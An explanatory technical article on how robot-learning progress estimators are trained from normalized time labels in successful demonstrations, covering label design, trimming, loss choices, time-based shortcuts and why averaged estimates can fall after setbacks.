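# Progress estimators trained with normalized time labels from successful demonstrations

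## What are normalized time labels, and why do robot learners use them?

A normalized time label is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a recording that has elapsed at a particular frame. Frame t of a recording with T frames gets the label t/T. Robotics researchers compute these labels for recordings of robots completing tasks and use them to train models that estimate how far along a task is. For example, in a 100-frame recording of a robot arm moving a cup from a table to a shelf, frame 25 gets the label 0.25 and frame 100 gets 1.00. Nobody has to look at the images to assign the labels, because they depend only on a frame's position in the recording. Frame 25 gets 0.25 whether the gripper is closing around the cup or hanging still above the table while the operator decides what to do.

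Methods differ slightly in where they start measuring time. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures time only from the start of the task, t₀, to its completion, t_S, so the label is (t − t₀)/(t_S − t₀). If the arm sits idle for the first 20 frames of the cup recording, frame 60 gets 40/80 = 0.50 instead of the plain formula's 0.60.

### Why one reward at the end is a weak signal

The cup recording is a demonstration, a run in which a person or an already skilled robot completes the task. The robot has to learn a policy, the rule that chooses its next action from what it observes. The simplest way to get a policy is imitation, training it to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. Policies trained this way still miss grasps and drop things, and they can fail badly in situations that no demonstration covered. Reinforcement learning tries to fix this with practice. The robot acts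 on its own in episodes called rollouts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy toward actions that led to more reward.

For a robot placing a cup on a shelf, the easiest reward to define is 1 if the cup ends up there and 0 otherwise. But a rollout in which the robot lifts the cup cleanly and clips the shelf edge in the last second gets the same 0 as one in which it never touches the cup. Early in training, nearly every rollout gets 0, so the learner has almost no successes to compare with failures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, likewise argues that terminal success signals cannot separate an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. The problem worsens as tasks get longer, because successes get rarer and more decisions come before any feedback.

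Engineers can write a denser reward by hand, for instance by rewarding the robot for every centimeter the cup moves toward the shelf. *RARM* (2026), which builds a reward from a single successful demonstration, describes such hand-made rewards as tedious to design and poor at transferring to other tasks. A learned progress score is meant to provide a dense reward without this manual design.

The benefit of denser rewards depends on the task. Nie and colleagues gave real robots 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks. With only the end-of-task reward, average success reached 23.3%. Adding rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose estimator trained partly on time labels, raised it to 37.8%. Their own estimator, which combines time labels with checked annotations of stalls and setbacks, raised it to 60.0%. Three tasks is a small sample, and neither estimator was trained on time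 labels alone. Still, Robometer's improvement suggests that adding even an imperfect running score can be much better than rewarding the robot only at the end.

### Four quantities that go by the name of progress

A number from 0 to 1 that rises during a task could mean several things, and much of the confusion about these estimators comes from mixing them up. Suppose that at frame 60 of the cup recording, the cup slips out of the gripper and lands upright on the table. The operator picks it up and gets it onto the shelf by frame 100. At frame 62, just after the drop, four such quantities are as follows.

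- The elapsed fraction of time is 0.62. This is exact, and it contains no information about the cup. It is also available only afterward, since T is unknown while an episode is still running. A model that scores a live robot therefore has to guess the fraction from images.
- Task progress, meaning how much of the task the physical state has achieved, is lower than it was at frame 59. How much lower is hard to say. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, treat task progress as a hidden quantity that depends on the physical state and that no algorithm gets to observe directly.
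- The chance of eventual success depends on who acts next. For a skilled operator with time to spare it has barely moved. For a policy that has never picked up a cup from that spot it may be close to zero. (Reinforcement learning has a near relative of this quantity, "value", which is the total reward expected from here on.)
- Whether the task is done now is a yes-or-no matter, and the answer is no. It can remain no at frame 98, with the cup touching the shelf and the gripper still holding it up.

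*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward models and sorts them by what they estimate. Some models estimate whether the task is done, and others estimate how far along it is. Some judge which of two runs is better, some estimate the remaining time or future reward, and a last group combines several of these. A score of 0.8 from one kind of model does not mean the same thing as 0.8 from another. After a drop like the one above, for example, a correct estimate of expected reward can stay high because recovery is likely, while a correct estimate of task progress has to fall.

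A normalized time label uses the fraction of a demonstration that has elapsed as a proxy for task progress. The two roughly agree when the demonstrator works at an even pace and nothing goes wrong. But even without mishaps, the same state can get different labels in different demonstrations. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) includes a task in which a robot has to lay a doll on its back with its head toward the robot's base. The 150 demonstrations last between 5.9 and 53.0 seconds, depending mostly on how the doll was lying at the start. They average about 17 seconds if pushing was enough and about 28 seconds if the robot also had to flip the doll. A belly-up doll that needs 17 more seconds of pushing would get the label 0 at the start of a push-only demonstration, but 11/28, or 0.39, in a 28-second demonstration that began with a flip. For this task, *Progress Predicts Policy* replaces normalized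 time with time remaining, measured on the same time scale for all demonstrations.

### Why the practice spread

Robot learners use normalized time labels mainly because any successful recording already provides them, whereas finer labels require somebody to watch the video. *Event2Reward* used both kinds. It pretrained on time labels for approximately 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human manipulation videos. Marking where robots stalled, lost progress or recovered took two passes by GPT-5.6 Sol, an independent human annotation of every run that was kept, and a third party to settle disagreements. On 8,146 of those runs, the model and human annotations agreed on the main event category 87.56% of the time, so the finer labels are open to dispute too.

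Other projects show a similar gap in scale. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset labeled with the stages of each task and the frames in which errors occur. It holds 3,156 episodes over two tasks, about 15.7 hours of robot operation. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) could use about 356,000 trajectories with some 59,000 distinct instructions from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot datasets, because t/T needed no annotator.

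Dividing by T also removes differences in length. The labels for a six-second recording and a fifty-second recording both run from just above 0 to 1, so a single model can train on both without anyone deciding how long the task should take. ReWiND uses this target instead of comparisons between pairs of frames, partly because a fixed number for each frame makes training more stable and partly because the output is already a reward between 0 and 1.

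The same division puts different tasks on one scale. The midpoints of a cup-shelving run and a shirt-folding run are both labeled 0.5, so engineers can write one rule for both. The scale is shared only in a limited sense, because a rise of 0.1 may represent one second of reaching in the first task and half a minute of smoothing cloth in the second.

### What the scores are used for

Roboticists use a model's progress scores for new videos in four main ways. The most direct is as a dense reward. In ReWiND, the robot receives the predicted progress as a reward at every step, plus a bonus when the task succeeds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a human supervisor, not the progress model, supplied the success signal for the bonus. Other systems reward the change in the score from one moment to the next and add this to the ordinary end-of-task reward, which is a form of reward shaping.

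Progress scores also help to choose or weight training data. According to *SARM2* (2026), imitation needs costly, high-quality demonstrations, and a reward model can reduce that need by giving better stretches of data more influence. *Grana* (2026) compares the scores of adjacent frames, 1/30 of a second apart, and gives each action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 in imitation training. In a task with ten subtasks, a human's action gets full weight if the score rises by more than 0.00035 in that step and no weight if it falls by more than 0.00013. These thresholds are so small that even slight noise in the estimator could change an action's weight. Zhao and colleagues use a coarser filter. They rank moments by how much the score rises over the stretch that follows, tag the top 20% as positive examples, and then prompt the trained policy for positive behavior. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) filters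 whole runs, storing a run as reusable experience if its highest progress score passes a threshold.

Progress scores can also be used to monitor a robot without changing the policy's reward. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) let a robot work by itself and hand control to a person when the score looks wrong. A short time window catches sharp drops, such as when an object slips from the gripper, and a longer one catches plateaus, such as when a grasp keeps missing. The person's corrections then become new training data. On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, which is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. They also used one configuration from simulation on four real tasks without retuning it, and the common scale made this possible. The experiments used Robometer,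 whose training data include failed runs, so they provide little evidence about a model trained only on time labels from successes.

Finally, a score can help decide when to stop. *ProgVLA* (2026), a small robot policy with a built-in progress output, frames self-monitoring as two questions, "How far along am I?" and "Have I finished?". Zhao and colleagues point to Gemini Robotics 1.5, a larger robot model from Google DeepMind, which uses progress through the stages of a task for planning and for judging completion. This use treats a measure of how far along the robot is as a measure of whether it has finished, but the two are different quantities, as the drop at frame 62 shows.

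Some of these uses need a more accurate score than others. Liang and colleagues observe that picking the best of several candidates only requires the score to rank them correctly, whereas a policy trained with a shaped reward optimizes against the score.

### From video embeddings to large estimators

The use of time in a video as a substitute for human labels predates the current estimators. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) filmed the same scene from several viewpoints. Without assigning progress numbers to frames, they trained a network to give similar internal codes to frames from the same moment and different codes to frames from nearby moments. To tell neighboring frames apart, the network had to detect things that change as a task proceeds, such as the amount of liquid in a cup. The robot was rewarded according to how closely its own camera view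 matched the corresponding frame of a human demonstration.

In 2021, Lee, Szot and colleagues described task progress as information "freely available in demonstrations" in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, and trained a model to predict it, mainly for simulated navigation, walking and manipulation. Their target was 0.95 raised to the number of steps left, rather than t/T. This value stays low for most of a long run and climbs steeply at the end. In the cup recording, frame 50 would get 0.08 and frame 90 would get 0.60. The reward was the increase in the predicted value from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues cite earlier uses of progress estimates as an extra reward, going back to a 1994 paper by M. J. Mataric.

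Progress estimators changed mostly in scale in 2025 and 2026. ReWiND trained a small network on top of pretrained image and text encoders that it left unchanged, while many later estimators build on vision-language models, which are large pretrained models that read images or video together with text. These estimators take a written instruction and a video and return a score, often for tasks outside their training data. Time remained a main source of their targets. *Motus2* (August 2026) labels a segment of a successful run with its length divided by the time still left, so ten frames starting at frame 50 of the cup recording get 10/50 = 0.2, and ten frames starting at frame 80 get 10/20 = 0.5. The much smaller *ProgVLA*, a policy with 0.1 billion parameters, also trains its progress output on a purely temporal target.

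In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues identify temporal structure as the most common source of progress labels among methods that need no human annotation of individual runs. The labels can take the form of t/T, a distance to the goal, or a ranking of earlier and later frames. They call this supervision highly scalable but say it requires task progress to correlate well enough with time.

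## How is a progress estimator trained on time labels?

Much of what a progress estimator learns depends on choices made before training, starting with which recordings to keep and where each one really ends.

### Choosing and trimming the recordings

The label t/T only makes sense if frame T shows a finished task, so the first step is to keep only the successful episodes. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their estimator, VLAC, on more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video. They describe every run in it as both successful and efficient.

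An episode also needs an instruction that names a goal, because most estimators receive the instruction together with the images. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened four of its data sources for such instructions and kept 83% of about 1.7 million recordings and segments. It removed placeholder text, notes about data quality, and instructions such as "approach the cabinet", which describe movement without manipulation.

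Finding the end of the task is harder because a person steering a robot typically finishes the task, then moves the arm back to a resting position before stopping the recording. Suppose the cup is on the shelf by frame 80 of the 100-frame recording, and the last 20 frames show the arm returning. Without trimming, the finished state is labeled 0.80, and a model trained on that label learns to treat the arm's return as the last 0.20 of the task. If the recording is trimmed at frame 80, the finished state is labeled 1.00, and the label for frame 40 rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

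In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) solved this by sampling 10 trajectories from each data source and marking by hand the frame in each at which the scene satisfied the instruction. They used the 90th percentile of those points as the cutoff for the whole source and labeled every later frame 1.0. This took about two minutes per source. Most cutoffs fell between 80% and 95% of the recording's length, although the published values range from 70% to 100%.

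Using one cutoff for a whole source is crude. About one run in ten finishes after it, so some frames of unfinished work are labeled as complete. In runs that finish well before it, some frames of finished work are labeled as incomplete. Ten samples also give only a loose estimate of a 90th percentile. Still, this is probably much better than assuming that the task finishes when the recording ends. For sources where operators stopped recording at very irregular times, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues didn't use time labels. They used the 108,118 trajectories from one such source, Galaxea Open-World, only to train the model to compare whole runs.

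One of VLAC's outputs is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the task is done. For this output, Zhai and colleagues labeled frames before 80% of the recording "not done" and frames after 95% "done". They left the frames in between, where completion is uncertain, unlabeled. VLAC's progress targets still run to the end of the recording.

Long recordings often contain several tasks. Huang and colleagues split them wherever the dataset marks subtasks, which turned 1.67 million episodes into 3.09 million segments, each with its own completion point. For one large source, Robometer's training data include both full tasks and subtasks, so a frame's progress label depends on the instruction paired with it. The frame in which a robot lifts the first orange can be the end of "pick orange" and an early frame of "put all the oranges in the basket".

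### How much of the video the model receives

A single frame takes the least compute to process, and a model can score it while the robot is still working. But one frame isn't enough when progress depends on what happened earlier. For example, one of Robometer's training sources includes instructions like "stir 3 times", and a spoon in a pot looks much the same on the first stir as on the third. A short window of recent frames shows whether a drawer is opening or closing, but it doesn't help much with counting stirs, which requires the history from the start of the episode to the current moment. Some models take the complete recording, including frames after the one being scored, so they can only score finished runs. The July 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this as a trade-off in which longer context provides stronger evidence but is less usable online.

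ReWiND and Robometer use the history up to the current frame. Robometer reduces this history to eight frames, always including the first and the current one, and repeats this for every new frame to get a score for each. VLAC takes two frames and estimates how much further along the second is.

Including past frames also creates a risk, because a model that receives 60 consecutive frames can learn that 60 frames have passed, which is close to the label it has to predict.

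### Fitting a number or a distribution

The direct method is regression. ReWiND (Zhang et al.) trains a network R to predict the label t/T from the images so far, o₁…o_t, and the instruction, z. Training minimizes the squared error (R(o₁…o_t, z) − t/T)², summed over all frames. If the network outputs 0.50 for a frame labeled 0.333, that frame adds about 0.028 to the sum.

When several frames look the same but have different labels, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of those labels. So a well-fitted estimator returns roughly the average fraction of time that had elapsed when demonstrations looked like the current frame. In the doll-turning task described earlier, a belly-up doll could have the label 0 in one demonstration and 0.39 in another. If both cases are equally common and look identical, the estimator will predict about 0.2, which is wrong for both.

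The alternative is to predict a distribution over bins. Robometer divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced bins and splits each label between the two nearest bin centers. Take frame 30 of a 90-frame demonstration, with the label 30/90 = 0.333. If the neighboring centers are 0.25 and 0.35, the label lies five-sixths of the way from the lower to the upper, so the lower bin gets a weight of (0.35 − 0.333)/0.10 ≈ 0.17 and the upper one gets 0.83. The network outputs ten probabilities, and training pushes them toward these weights with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. To read out a score, Robometer multiplies each center by its probability and adds up the results. For a perfect prediction, that is 0.17 × 0.25 + 0.83 × 0.35, which returns 0.333 when the weights are not rounded. (With ten centers running from 0.05 to 0.95, the readout could never exceed 0.95, which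 would matter to anyone setting a completion threshold at 0.98.)

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues chose bins because they can represent several plausible answers at once. For the belly-up doll, the network can put half of its probability near 0 and half near 0.39. But the usual readout is the mean, which is again about 0.2, so the extra information is lost unless someone looks at the whole distribution. Huang and colleagues' reason is more practical. The training signal from cross-entropy doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the error, which matters when some targets are hundreds of times larger than others, as theirs are.

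### Time remaining

Instead of the fraction elapsed, a model can learn how much time is left. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, do this for a robot policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Each step of an episode costs 1, and the last step costs nothing if the episode succeeds and a large constant, C_fail, if it fails. Adding up the costs from step t to the end gives the target:

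- −(T − t) in a successful episode,
- −(T − t) − C_fail in a failed one.

They then divide the values by each task's maximum episode length, so they lie between −1 and 0, and train a network to predict a distribution over 201 bins. If the longest episode lasts 500 steps, step 100 of a successful 300-step run gets the value −200/500 = −0.4.

Dividing by a task-wide maximum preserves differences in demonstration length, which t/T removes. A quick 150-step demonstration starts at −0.3 and a slow 300-step one at −0.6, while t/T starts both near 0. The target also depends on who is acting, so it is a value in the reinforcement-learning sense and not a measure of the physical state alone. Amin and colleagues first train the value function on demonstrations. For each new task, they then add the robot's own attempts, with each episode labeled as a success or failure. The training data therefore includes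 failed runs, which are absent when a model is trained with t/T on successes alone.

RynnValue predicts the time left until completion in seconds. For a frame at time t_i and completion at time t_G, the target is max(0, t_G − t_i), so every frame after completion gets 0. Half of the training labels are below 11.6 seconds, but the longest is 636 seconds, so most evenly spaced bins would cover long durations that rarely occur. Huang and colleagues therefore place their 256 bin centers according to how often each duration occurs. As a result, 119 centers fall within the last 10 seconds before completion, while the two highest are at 217 and 636 seconds.

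The RynnValue paper presents time remaining as a better target than normalized progress, but the choice between seconds and fractions seems to explain only a small part of RynnValue's lead over Robometer in the main comparison. Models ranked failed, suboptimal and successful runs recorded on robot setups outside the training data. Their rankings were scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a model orders every pair of runs as the annotators did and −1 if it reverses every pair. RynnValue averaged 0.704, against 0.292 for a version of Robometer trained on progress labels alone. A version of RynnValue trained on normalized progress reached 0.667. The rest of the lead over Robometer presumably comes from other differences between the two systems, such as training data, model size and the precautions against clock-reading described below.

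### Relative progress and ranking

VLAC's target, which *Motus2* borrows, describes the step between two frames. For a step from frame i to a frame Δt later, the target is Δt/(T − i), the share of the remaining time that the step uses up. In a 100-frame demonstration, the step from frame 20 to frame 40 has a target of 20/80 = 0.25, and the step from frame 60 to frame 80 has a target of 20/40 = 0.50. The second target is twice as large because only half as much time remains at frame 60 as at frame 20. Backward steps have negative targets, so the step from frame 60 to frame 40 has a target of −20/40 = −0.50.

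Idle time at the start of a recording doesn't change this target, because it shifts i and T equally, but idle time at the end does. If the task is finished at frame 80 but the recording continues, the step from frame 60 to frame 80 gets a label of 0.50 instead of 1.00, even though it completes the task.

The relative target can be converted into t/T and back, so it is still tied to time. If a run has reached the fraction p and the next step has the relative value c, the new fraction is p + (1 − p)c. Starting at 0.20 with c = 0.25 gives 0.40, and starting at 0.60 with c = 0.50 gives 0.80, which are the normalized time labels of frames 40 and 80. Zhai and colleagues state that they assume progress is positively correlated with time. They make one exception for static scenes, setting the target to 0 when two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels. This catches a frozen robot, but not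 an arm that moves without making progress.

*TimeRewarder* (2025), a related method, also uses pairs of frames. It trains a model on expert videos to predict the temporal distance between two frames, and derives a reward from that prediction. It needs no record of the robot's actions, so ordinary video is enough.

In ranking, the model gives each frame a score s, and training only requires that later frames score higher than earlier ones. A common loss for an earlier frame i and a later frame j is −log σ(s_j − s_i), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the earlier frame scores 0.4 and the later one 0.6, the loss is about 0.60. If the scores are swapped, it is about 0.80. The loss doesn't depend on the size of the time gap, so ranking doesn't assume that the demonstrator works at an even pace. It still assumes that every later moment is better, even if the robot did nothing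 between the two frames. In their survey, Liang and colleagues list Video-Language Critic as an example of this approach.

All of these targets are based on time, but the methods differ in whether they train on real failures. The value function of Amin and colleagues does, as does *Motus2*, which adds failed and task-irrelevant runs as negative examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, Video-Language Critic also uses failed runs, which they object are burdensome to collect. Robometer learns from failures by comparing them with better runs, not by giving their frames time labels. VLAC, TimeRewarder and RynnValue compute their time targets as though each recording leads to completion. Some methods, including VLAC and ReWiND, also create artificial setbacks by reversing frames.

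### How a model can read time without reading the task

A network learns to use whichever features of its input predict the label most easily. Here the label measures time, so the model can fit its training data well by using anything that reveals the time, without relying much on the cup.

Demonstrations can make it easy for a model to rely on elapsed time. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines tasks in which a robot must repeat a movement a set number of times. Elapsed time alone, with no images, predicted the number of completed repetitions correctly 89% of the time in one task and 80% in another, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. The demonstrations ran at a steady pace with almost no idle stretches, so training did not penalize a model for relying on elapsed time. The paper studies policies with memory, not progress estimators, but estimators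 learn from the same sort of recordings and have time as their explicit target, so they should be more prone to this problem.

Position codes can also leak time information to the estimator. Many estimators use a transformer, a type of network that commonly receives a code for each frame's place in the sequence. Without some information about order, it might confuse pushing with pulling. But if every frame has a code and most demonstrations are of similar length, the code nearly determines t/T. Zhang and colleagues say that the model can "cheat" this way, so ReWiND puts a position code on the first frame only. The model can then identify the start without receiving a running count of frames.

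Zhang and colleagues also tested putting codes on all frames. On successful demonstrations of unseen tasks, the rank correlation between score and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But when the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts, the correlation with the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the model had learned to predict rising scores whatever the input. The tasks were simulated, with only two rollouts of each kind per task, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the change clearly improved results on the first test and worsened them on the second.

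The length and spacing of clips can also reveal time. If every training clip had eight evenly spaced frames and ended at completion, the labels would be 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1.00 in every clip, and a model could predict them from each frame's position without using the images. Robometer uses eight frames for every clip, partly so that a model can't use length to judge which of two runs is better. But it picks the start and end of each clip at random, so the eighth frame doesn't have to be the end of the task.

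RynnValue goes further by sampling its eight frames at irregular intervals and changing their order. Half of the training sequences are in random order, and the rest mostly move forward with occasional steps back. Huang and colleagues removed each precaution in turn and repeated the ranking test described above, where the full model scored 0.704. The score fell to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames and to 0.159 without shuffling. Both drops are far larger than the 0.037 difference between predicting seconds and predicting normalized progress, so for this model, how the input was handled mattered much more than the choice of time target.

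A subtler shortcut is for the model to extrapolate from its earlier estimates. If it has just estimated 40, 35 and 30 seconds remaining, 25 is a good guess for the next frame whatever the image shows. RynnValue therefore blocks each estimate from using the internal representations behind the others during training. Training without this block lowered the score to 0.611. Oddly, lifting the block only after training raised the score from 0.646 to 0.704. Huang and colleagues think the earlier representations may supply useful context, but they point out that the test only uses the score at the end of each run. The test therefore can't establish whether the model detects a setback in the middle.

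Shuffling can also help without any training. Generative Value Learning, described in the survey by Liang and colleagues, gives a general vision-language model the frames of a video in random order and asks how complete the task is in each. Because the frames are out of order, the model can't get the right answers by raising its estimate with each frame.

Some vision-language models receive the time as text. Qwen3-VL, the model family Robometer builds on, puts a time stamp between the frames of a video. *Speak When You See It* (2026) tests whether assistants that watch a person carry out a task rely on such cues. It pairs two moments with the same elapsed time, only one of which shows a completed step. A model that uses only elapsed time gets 50% of these pairs right, and one that also uses the typical duration of each instruction gets 65%. The trained assistant got 90–92% right, and changing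 the time stamps didn't affect its decisions. So a model can receive time stamps without relying on them, at least if its training data include pairs like these. A similar test for robot progress estimators would be easy to build from demonstrations of different speeds.

Training on mismatched instructions helps with a related problem, in which the model ignores the task and gives a rising score to any competent-looking video. ReWiND pairs some videos with the wrong instruction and sets the target to 0 for every frame, so a frame's position no longer determines its label. VLAC does the same with 5% probability for each pair it samples. RynnValue swaps the instruction in 10% of its samples, but drops the time-remaining target for them and trains the model to output text saying that the video and instruction don't match.

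These precautions keep the model from getting the time directly, but they don't change the labels, and the images still contain cues to the time. For example, if operators always return the arm to the same resting position at the end, an image of the arm on its way there suggests a late frame, regardless of frame order.

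## Why do time labels assume that progress only increases?

A normalized time label rises by 1/T from each frame to the next, from t/T to (t + 1)/T, whatever the robot does, so the label can never go down. In the 100-frame cup recording, every frame adds 0.01, including the frames in which the cup falls out of the gripper and all the frames the operator spends picking it up again.

### Every action in an episode gets the same credit

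Many uses of a progress score depend on how much it changes, not on its level. To judge a short sequence of actions, a training system can subtract the score at frame t from the score H frames later. This change often serves as an estimate of the actions' advantage, meaning how much better they leave things than expected. With raw time labels, the subtraction gives

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

The frame number t cancels out, so the difference is the same everywhere in the episode. With H = 10, every ten-frame stretch of the cup recording gets 0.10, whether the robot lifts the cup, drops it or sets it on the shelf. These differences therefore can't be used to rank a helpful action above a harmful one from the same episode.

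Between episodes, the label differences vary only with the episode length T. Ten frames add 0.10 to the label in a 100-frame recording and 0.05 in a 200-frame one, so dropping the cup in the short recording scores higher than placing it perfectly in the long one. If engineers tagged the top 20% of moments by this measure, they would mostly tag the shortest demonstrations from beginning to end. These tags would have some use, since quick demonstrations probably contain fewer mistakes on average, but sorting the recordings by length would give the same result.

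Other time-based targets have the same problem. In a successful episode of any length, time remaining falls by H frames over every stretch of H frames. VLAC's relative target, Δt/(T − i), varies within an episode for a fixed Δt only because less time remains. In a 100-frame episode, if the cup falls between frames 55 and 65, that stretch gets 10/45 = 0.22, while a clean grasp between frames 20 and 30 gets 10/80 = 0.125.

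### The same state gets different labels in different episodes

Suppose the task is to flatten a shirt and then fold it. In a quick demonstration, flattening and folding each take 30 seconds, so the flattened shirt gets the label 30/60 = 0.50. In a second demonstration, a grasp slips after 50 seconds, the shirt wrinkles, and the operator has to smooth it again. Flattening takes 70 seconds in total and folding takes 30, so the flattened shirt gets the label 70/100 = 0.70. The labels differ even though the shirt is in the same condition and the same work remains.

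The slip also lowers the labels of earlier frames, because it makes T larger. Ten seconds into the task, the frame is labeled 0.17 in the quick demonstration and 0.10 in the slow one, even if the two operators have done exactly the same things so far.

The spread can be much wider than in this example. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for a fully flattened shirt, since the number of flattening motions depends on how the shirt was lying at the start. Their remedy is to have people mark the stages of each task. Time remaining works well for the two demonstrations above because the delay came before the shirt was flattened, so both flattened shirts are 30 seconds from completion. But if the second operator had lost those 40 seconds while folding, the values would be 30 and 70 seconds.

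Zhao and colleagues also warn that when identical states have different labels, a model can reduce its training error by using an irrelevant detail that correlates with the difference. For example, if the slower demonstrations mostly show red shirts, the model can fit the labels better by giving flattened red shirts higher scores.

### Why a trained estimator can fall when its labels never do

If the two flattened shirts look the same to the model, it has to give both the same score, c, as with the belly-up doll. When the two cases are equally common, the average squared error is

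L(c) = ½(c − 0.50)² + ½(c − 0.70)².

Its derivative is (c − 0.50) + (c − 0.70) = 2c − 1.20, which is zero at c = 0.60, so the best score is the average of the two labels. If the quick case were three times as common, the best score would be 0.55. In general, for an input x with varying labels y, the derivative of the expected squared error is 2(c − E[y | x]), where E[y | x] is the average label over all training frames with input x. A perfectly fitted estimator therefore returns that average, whether it predicts a single number or reports the mean of a distribution over bins.

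Labels can only rise within an episode, but the estimator averages labels from different episodes, and that average can fall. In the second demonstration, the shirt is nearly flat just before the slip, with a label of 0.49, and wrinkled just after it, with a label of 0.50. Suppose nine other demonstrations contain both states, with labels of about 0.45 for the nearly flat shirt and 0.30 for the wrinkled one. The average over all ten is then about 0.45 before the slip and (9 × 0.30 + 0.50)/10 = 0.32 after it, so the estimate drops by 0.13.

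*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a two-armed robot. The paper's model was trained to predict the number of steps left until the goal, a label that falls by one at every step. In one attempt to insert a peg into a socket, the prediction fell as the peg approached the socket and rose when the robot dropped it. The prediction stayed high after the robot picked the peg up at an angle that ruled out insertion. It fell when the robot dropped the peg again, because the robot could now grasp it properly. These examples are hand-picked, so they show only that such estimates are possible.

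Ghasemipour and colleagues also show that the average label for this target is the negative of the demonstrators' value function, so it may be far too optimistic for a robot that is worse at recovering than the demonstrators.

*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. A professional data collector picked 120 pairs of frames from a difficult peg-insertion task, with small but important differences in position within each pair. For example, one frame might show the peg just above the hole, and a later frame might show it after it had drifted sideways. A raw time label gets this order wrong because it rates the later frame higher. An estimator trained on plain time labels chose the better frame in 70.0% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so training seems to recover some information that the labels of a single episode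 lack.

### When averaging fails

Averaging helps most when a setback returns the task to a state that many demonstrations passed through earlier, such as when a dropped cup lands upright near its starting point. If the cup instead lands on its side behind the shelf, there are few or no labels to average, because successful demonstrations rarely contain anything like that state. The model still produces a score, but the score depends on how the network generalizes.

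*Progress Predicts Policy* states this gap mathematically. If a scoring function fits the demonstrations, adding a smooth function that is zero on every demonstrated state leaves the fit unchanged but can change the scores everywhere else. In the paper's experiment, a model trained only on progress labels ordered the frames of its training demonstrations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. But the change in action that raised its score fastest had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the demonstrator's action, where 1 would mean the same direction. A policy that followed the score in this way succeeded in 1 of 2,000 simulated episodes. The direction that raises the score fastest also depends on a learned model of how actions change the scene, so the progress labels may not cause all of the mismatch.

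Averaging also fails if the input reveals how much time has passed. The model then averages over frames with similar elapsed times, which also have similar labels, so its estimate keeps rising. De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* by replacing every frame of human activity videos with random noise. Models without memory had no information to use, so they returned the average label, 0.5, for every frame. Models with memory could still count frames, and their error approached that of a simple baseline that returns the average label for each frame number. For frame 200, for example, it averages the labels of frame 200 across all training videos at least that long.

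On real videos of sports and cooking, almost all of the models did no better than on noise. They did better on videos of gallbladder surgery, and in two of those videos their estimates fell when the first surgical instrument appeared. The networks were much weaker than current ones, so these results are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for judging today's estimators.

Removing an explicit clock may not stop an estimator from relying on elapsed time. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* tested a policy whose memory holds 32 frames, spaced evenly over the episode and stamped with their times. The robot had to pick up and place a cube a set number of times, then press a button. Adding two five-second pauses cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, almost always because it pressed the button too early. Keeping the pause frames out of memory restored success to nearly the original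 level. Running the time stamps 50% faster, without any pauses, also caused early presses and reduced successes to 18. But a version trained without time stamps still succeeded only 21 times with the pauses, because the pause frames took up places in memory. An estimator that receives evenly spaced frames from the whole episode could have the same weakness. *Progress Predicts Policy* identifies the arm's motion as another implicit clock.

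The same image can belong to different stages of a task. Consider a robot that has to press a button eight times. The scene looks the same just before each press, but the true progress rises from 0 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8. A model that receives only the current frame has to give all eight moments the same score. Even with more training data or a larger network, its average error on these moments can't fall below 0.25, which is the error it gets by always predicting their average progress, 0.44.

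A model given the whole history has the missing information but may not use it. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five progress models on 120 episodes of tasks in which the current frame is not enough to judge progress. The models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, and models with access to the full history also made large errors. In one episode with eight button presses, a model gave nearly the same score for every press.

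Zhang and colleagues then replaced the overall instruction with a handwritten description of the current step, which cut the errors by 77–82%, but this test also started each step's estimate at the correct progress value. When each step started from the model's own previous estimate, the errors fell by 7–70%. Robometer's error, for example, was 25.4 with the original instruction, 11.4 with the descriptions alone, and 4.9 with the correct starting values as well. Describing the current step therefore helps, but for some models most of the improvement came from the correct starting values.

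Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, built an extreme version of this problem. They took demonstrations of a robot picking up drinks and attached a reversed copy to the end of each, so the robot appeared to do the task and then undo it. Every frame occurred twice, with labels that added up to 1, such as 0.2 and 0.8. The average label for every image was therefore 0.5, so appearance alone contained no usable signal. An estimator trained on these sequences gave erratic output that was uncorrelated with the labels.

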